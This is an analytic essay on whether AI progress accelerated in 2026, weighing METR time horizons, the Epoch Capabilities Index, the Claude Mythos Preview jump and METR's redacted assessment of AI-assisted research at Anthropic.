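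Progress at 65% of the predicted pace would delay the scenario less than one might expect. Its main events take place between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, they would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the 65% case.

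AI 2027 deserves credit for describing 2025 better than most people would have. But its self-graded predictions concern the years before AI takes over its own development. Ordinary fast progress would have produced similar results, so the score is good evidence for the first step in the argument but very weak evidence for a multiplier of 50.

### What task length leaves out

METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Developers can train AI on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is vague or slow to appear. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in several measures of AI capability and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

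METR has begun to test AI systems on work that requires more judgement. In one task, the systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test is a large part of research, so the first result bears directly on the step from an automated programmer to an automated researcher. Two tasks are too few to show how quickly AI is closing the gap with people on such work.

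*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, based on figures the company published in *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents do well at monitoring training runs but fail about three-quarters of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on real work inside the company, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours that METR measured on its own tasks.

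The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the true gap is far larger. In that piece, an extrapolation of METR's measure gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either the extrapolation or AI 2027 implied.

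The factor of 133 is misleading as a criticism of METR. The 27 hours in METR's own November results is the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time has to be shorter, and is about seven hours if b is 1. The 80% length is also very sensitive to tasks that AI fails for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information. If one real task in ten is impossible as given, an AI has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80%, but only 56% of them to reach 50%. If one in five is impossible, it can't exceed 80%.

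Even a constant tenfold gap would put AI's performance on real work about 3.3 doublings behind its performance on the test, or a year at the recent rate. If the gap widened, as Naam's figures suggest, the test would become a steadily worse guide to when AI can run a research project. Four months of data from one company can't establish whether the gap is widening.

Task length is an even weaker guide to the economy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often people treat a benchmark of software tasks as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of all knowledge workers. The measure doesn't include the cost of using an AI or cover the many jobs that depend on colleagues, customers or physical work. Even useful systems can take years to spread. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the scenario's prediction for 2025 but was still less than 0.1% of American output.

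### Patel, Erdil and the software explosion

By November 2026, some forecasters had stopped relying on task length and were looking at what AI had achieved. Earlier that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he estimated that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030 at the latest.

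Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind most. In 2024 AI could barely solve high-school competition problems, and in 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI still showed little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new areas of mathematics. Patel answered that AI had solved a Millennium problem without those abilities.

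Patel then argued that AI research suits these systems better than mathematics does. Mathematicians mainly want understanding, so a long list of settled conjectures is of limited value to them, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work, even if no one can explain them. Patel's example is the transformer network, which the researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented two years earlier because much of what it needed was already known. An AI that keeps combining known ideas might find many similar improvements.

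This is a good reason to expect AI to contribute a great deal to AI research, and it answers part of the objection about judgement. But the comparison with mathematics leaves out the time and computing power needed to check results. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, but finding out whether a new method improves a large model may take weeks and a great deal of computing power. A method that works in a small experiment can also fail in a large one. Mathematics therefore shows that AI can search very well when tests are quick and need little computing power, a condition that AI research only partly meets.

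In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that current systems lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, and doesn't claim that they can do every job. The forecast depends on automated researchers fixing such weaknesses quickly.

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has seen the same advances and gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil has nonetheless made the case, with Tamay Besiroglu, for eventual explosive economic growth.

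Erdil traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano to one premise, the *software-only singularity*. This is an intelligence explosion in which AI software improves by many orders of magnitude while computing power stays fixed and data stays roughly fixed, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this within three years. Patel's forecast depends on something very similar, because it assumes automated research will compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

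Advances in mathematics make it more likely that AI will be able to do the research, but not necessarily that the research will keep producing gains without more computing power. To move from Erdil's 20% probability of a software explosion to 50%, someone would need evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion will happen as if it won't. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that even the lower one justifies serious preparation.

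Their predictions for 2027 differ more sharply. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. If AI has only the abilities Erdil described by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo's forecast will have failed, but a software explosion could still happen later. Better evidence that such an explosion is possible would be a company whose AI improved at an increasing rate while its computing power grew slowly or not at all.

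## The 2026 jump in AI capability and the search for its cause

If AI is speeding up its own development, new models should begin to appear well ahead of the old trend. Claude Mythos Preview looked like a possible early case. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, two months after its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, and considered it too good at breaking into computer systems for general release. Selected organisations could use it to secure their software through Project Glasswing, which offered up to $100 million in free credits. Anthropic credited the improvement to human research but did not explain what its researchers had done.

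Outsiders could therefore measure the jump before anyone had publicly explained it. Its implications for later models depended on its cause. A company can't soon repeat an unusually large training run, whereas AI that speeds up research should keep improving every later model.

### How an index combines many tests

The best models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark, or standard test, so a single test can't track progress for long. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines dozens of them into one number for each model. It assumes that

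expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher and 88% when it is two units higher.

Epoch AI estimates C and D by finding the values that best fit all the known scores together. If one model scores 88% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one, the hard test must be two units harder. Epoch AI can then compare an old model that took only the easy test with a new one that took only the hard test. Finally, it rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

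The index ranks models more reliably than it measures the distances between them. The assumed formula sets the size of a unit, and there is no independent way to check that going from 130 to 140 takes as much extra ability as going from 140 to 150. Any claim that AI is improving "twice as fast" on such an index depends on that assumption.

### How far the model stood above the trend

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes internal tests. Anthropic's leading models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, equivalent to about five months of progress at the earlier rate.

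The implied speed-up depends on when the faster trend began. If it began with Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, progress rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.9 times as fast. If it began with Opus 4.6, progress rose from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.3 times as fast. But the higher figure rests on a single two-month gap between models. If Anthropic had announced the later model one month later, progress would have been about 2.9 times as fast.

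Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reported that Mythos Preview showed six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but was roughly on trend according to outsiders' estimates of its ECI score. Todd suspected that Anthropic's index contained more programming tasks. A commenter replied that the outside estimate was only a conversion of Anthropic's own scores, so it wasn't an independent measurement. Both results could still be correct, because Anthropic had been behind its rivals on the index, and a company that catches up can make a large jump without moving the industry ahead of its trend.

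The evidence is strongest for cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks in the same way and put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. They had also relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum.

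Most of those tests measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software. It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding weaknesses. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had already checked, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier systems were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

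A jump of seven months is small compared with the historical jumps that AI Impacts collected, which were all at least ten years. But seven months is a long time for software defenders, who may have only days to fix a flaw before somebody exploits it.

Revenue is another possible measure, and it doesn't require a benchmark. Todd calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But total revenue growth can accelerate even if no company's growth does. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total. Todd thought that Anthropic's growing share explained most of the apparent acceleration.

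### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scores

Researchers had already argued about whether AI acquires abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the improvement.

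Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these leaps came from the way the tests were scored. More than 92% of the reported cases in one large collection of tests used one of two all-or-nothing measures. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement in arithmetic became smooth. They did not rule out that some abilities appear suddenly.

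Later research supported part of each position. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests, models do no better than guessing until their error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that a little extra training on a task can bring out an ability in models otherwise too weak to show it. In some cases, this let them predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

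A leap that comes from all-or-nothing scoring can still matter, because some real tasks are all-or-nothing. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at a simulated attack on a computer network run by the UK's AI Security Institute, and every other model failed every time. If such an attack has ten steps and the success rate at each step rises from 70% to 89%, the chance of completing it rises from 3% to 31%. The underlying skill has improved gradually, but an attacker can now sometimes complete an attack that almost always failed before.

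### Faster progress since 2024

Epoch AI also tested whether progress had sped up over a longer period. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures and checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from fitting a separate line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first appeared in 2024. These models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, so the analysis can't establish how fast progress is now.

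The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that companies had not focused their recent training on such conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

The three measures may share an artefact, which would make their agreement weaker confirmation. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, the tasks reasoning models do best, and they seem to separate models more sharply than older tests do. Suppose the new tests have a discrimination parameter, a, of 1.5 but the index treats it as 1. If a model's capability rises by one unit, taking its score on these tests from 50% to 82%, the index records a gain of 1.5 units. METR's measure joins a set of very short tasks to a set of longer ones, and its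 acceleration begins near the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones.

Epoch AI estimates a separate value of *a* for each benchmark, but that removes the problem only if all the benchmarks follow the same curve, which is doubtful. The objection is a good reason not to treat the ECI and the time horizons as independent confirmation of each other, though it doesn't show that the acceleration wasn't real.

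A gradual change in benchmarks is a weaker objection to the jump in April 2026, because it can't explain why one model beat another on the same tests two months later. It could still affect the estimated size of the jump. Much of Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity came from benchmarks that were new that spring, and a different choice of tests might change the estimate from seven months to four or ten.

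### Candidate causes

The possible explanations for the jump have different implications for later models:

| Cause | What later models should show |
|---|---|
| Chance | A return to the old trend |
| An unusually large training run | A lead that stays about the same size, with smaller models still on trend |
| Better training methods | Similar gains in smaller models |
| AI help with research | A lead that keeps growing without faster growth in computing power |
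| A flaw in the index | A smaller lead, or none, on tests outside the index |

On Anthropic's index, an observer would have to wait more than two months after Mythos Preview to tell a single step from a doubling in the speed of progress, because at two months they would differ by only about two points. After six months, a new leading model should be back on the old trend line if the jump was chance, 5.8 points above it if the jump was a single step, and 12.6 points above it if progress had doubled in speed.

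Much of the early evidence favoured a large training run as the cause of the jump. Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Nine days later, Anthropic announced the smaller Claude Opus 4.7, which scored one point above the old trend line, putting it less than a month ahead. A size effect would produce this result, which also counts somewhat against a general improvement in methods. It is weaker evidence against AI help, because Opus 4.7 was probably almost finished before Mythos Preview could have contributed much.

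The help researchers got from AI seemed too small to explain the jump. In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Even if that were right, Anthropic expected it to make overall progress less than twice as fast, because research also needs computing power. Making six months of progress in two months would require a threefold speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the productivity gain at about 1.6 times, which Todd took to mean that progress was about 20% faster.

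The poll was poor evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to disclose the wording of the question and how long people had spent on it. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey had little value as evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse answer choices and question framing. In a separate METR study, programmers greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up. Todd concluded that catching up and a large training run were the most plausible causes of the jump, which was a reasonable judgement given what was public in the spring.

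### What later models showed

The models Anthropic released after April left the question open. Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cybersecurity. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate.

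Anthropic gave METR the scores of unreleased models that only Anthropic staff could use, and METR dated each one to when most employees gained access. With these models included, progress stayed faster after the jump, and Mowshowitz says a single step no longer fits. It is therefore much less likely that chance or a one-time increase in model size is the whole explanation, though a large training run may still explain why the jump came in April.

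### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Markus Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace.

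This finding covers tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to grade. News reports often left that out. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) begins by saying that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main published figures. Scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. That range reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the central estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's estimate for models from all developers was 1.4, so some of the acceleration may be specific to Anthropic. An unusually slow period before October 2025 would make the later speed-up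 look larger than it was.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered a good deal when the acceleration began. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, then on that guess AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas.

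Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She assumed that computing power and better algorithms normally contribute equally to progress, and that computing power keeps growing at its old pace. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Cotra used a range of two to three times. She also assumed that finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the researchers' speed. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. She raised the figure to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

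That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in an October poll. But the agreement depends on the assumption that progress in algorithms rises with the square root of researchers' speed. If it rose with the 0.3 power instead, a twelvefold speed-up would make algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast and overall progress less than 1.6 times as fast.

Code output is another rough check. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated from this that researchers were at least twice as productive, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. AI can easily write longer code than a person would, so the code may well be less concise than before.

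The case that AI help caused the faster trend was much stronger in November than in April. METR had ruled out the main rival explanation, and its staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But there is little public evidence for the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of METR's reasons for it.

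### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. It said this information could help other developers go faster. The redactions cover METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted evidence.

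Outsiders therefore have to treat the attribution to AI as expert testimony. If someone thought there was a 30% chance that AI was the main cause, learning METR's conclusion should raise their estimate to about 53%, assuming METR would reach that conclusion 80% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. The evidence itself might justify much more confidence, or less. METR writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain.

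METR's account is fairly good testimony. METR took no payment and controlled its own conclusions. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague check that person's work. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and other research. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Neither the public nor a rival evaluator can repeat the analysis.

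An earlier disclosure shows how much a company's summary can leave out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public sentence was defensible, but "about two" would have told readers much more about what Anthropic knew. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

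That threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra read METR's results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra notes that in early November the company had said in its S-1, a securities filing, only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended S-1 of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

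The two positions may be closer than they seem, because they use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the threshold uses the fastest earlier rate. If that rate was 20% above METR's average, a 1.9-fold speed-up over the average would be about a 1.6-fold speed-up over the fastest rate. It is sensible for a policy to count expected progress, since a company should prepare before an acceleration arrives. But an announcement based on expectations adds little to the public evidence that the acceleration has already happened, and outsiders can't check the forecasts behind it.

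### From one leap to the next

People can accept that a leap occurred without knowing its cause. Physicists accepted the superconducting ceramics of the 1980s without an agreed theory of how they worked, because other laboratories could repeat the measurements. The evidence for the advance in exploiting software flaws is similar, since several organisations tested Mythos Preview and found it well ahead of other models. The claim that AI is now the main cause of Anthropic's faster progress has not yet been independently confirmed.

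If the cause of the jump is unknown, a forecaster can only estimate the chance of another from how often jumps have happened. Anthropic's old trend line is based on eight models, and Mythos Preview, the ninth, is the only one to have jumped above it. A standard rule for estimating the chance of a rare event adds one to the number of jumps and two to the number of models, which gives 2/11, or 18%, for the next leading model. Another jump is therefore unlikely, but likely enough to prepare for.

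Knowing the cause would change this figure a great deal. If the jump came from a training run that used five times the usual computation, and computing power for training grows 3.6-fold a year, a second jump of the same size could not come for about fifteen months. If the jump came from AI help, the next one could come sooner and be larger.

The faster trend includes several models over a year, so it supports a somewhat stronger forecast than the jump alone: it is reasonable to expect Anthropic's next few models to improve faster than the old rate. The scores show progress speeding up only once, which isn't enough to tell whether it will speed up again, as it does in a more dramatic extrapolation that Cotra considers. In that extrapolation, better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI, and superintelligence arrives within a year.

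It may take a long time to settle this with new scores. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's models would gain about 26 points on its index over the next year. If their rate of progress doubled again during that year, they would gain about 37. But at a steady pace, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the present speed-up would produce gains of 15 to 39 points, so even a year of results might fit both a steady pace and an accelerating one. The redacted estimates of progress in algorithms might make it possible to tell the two apart sooner.
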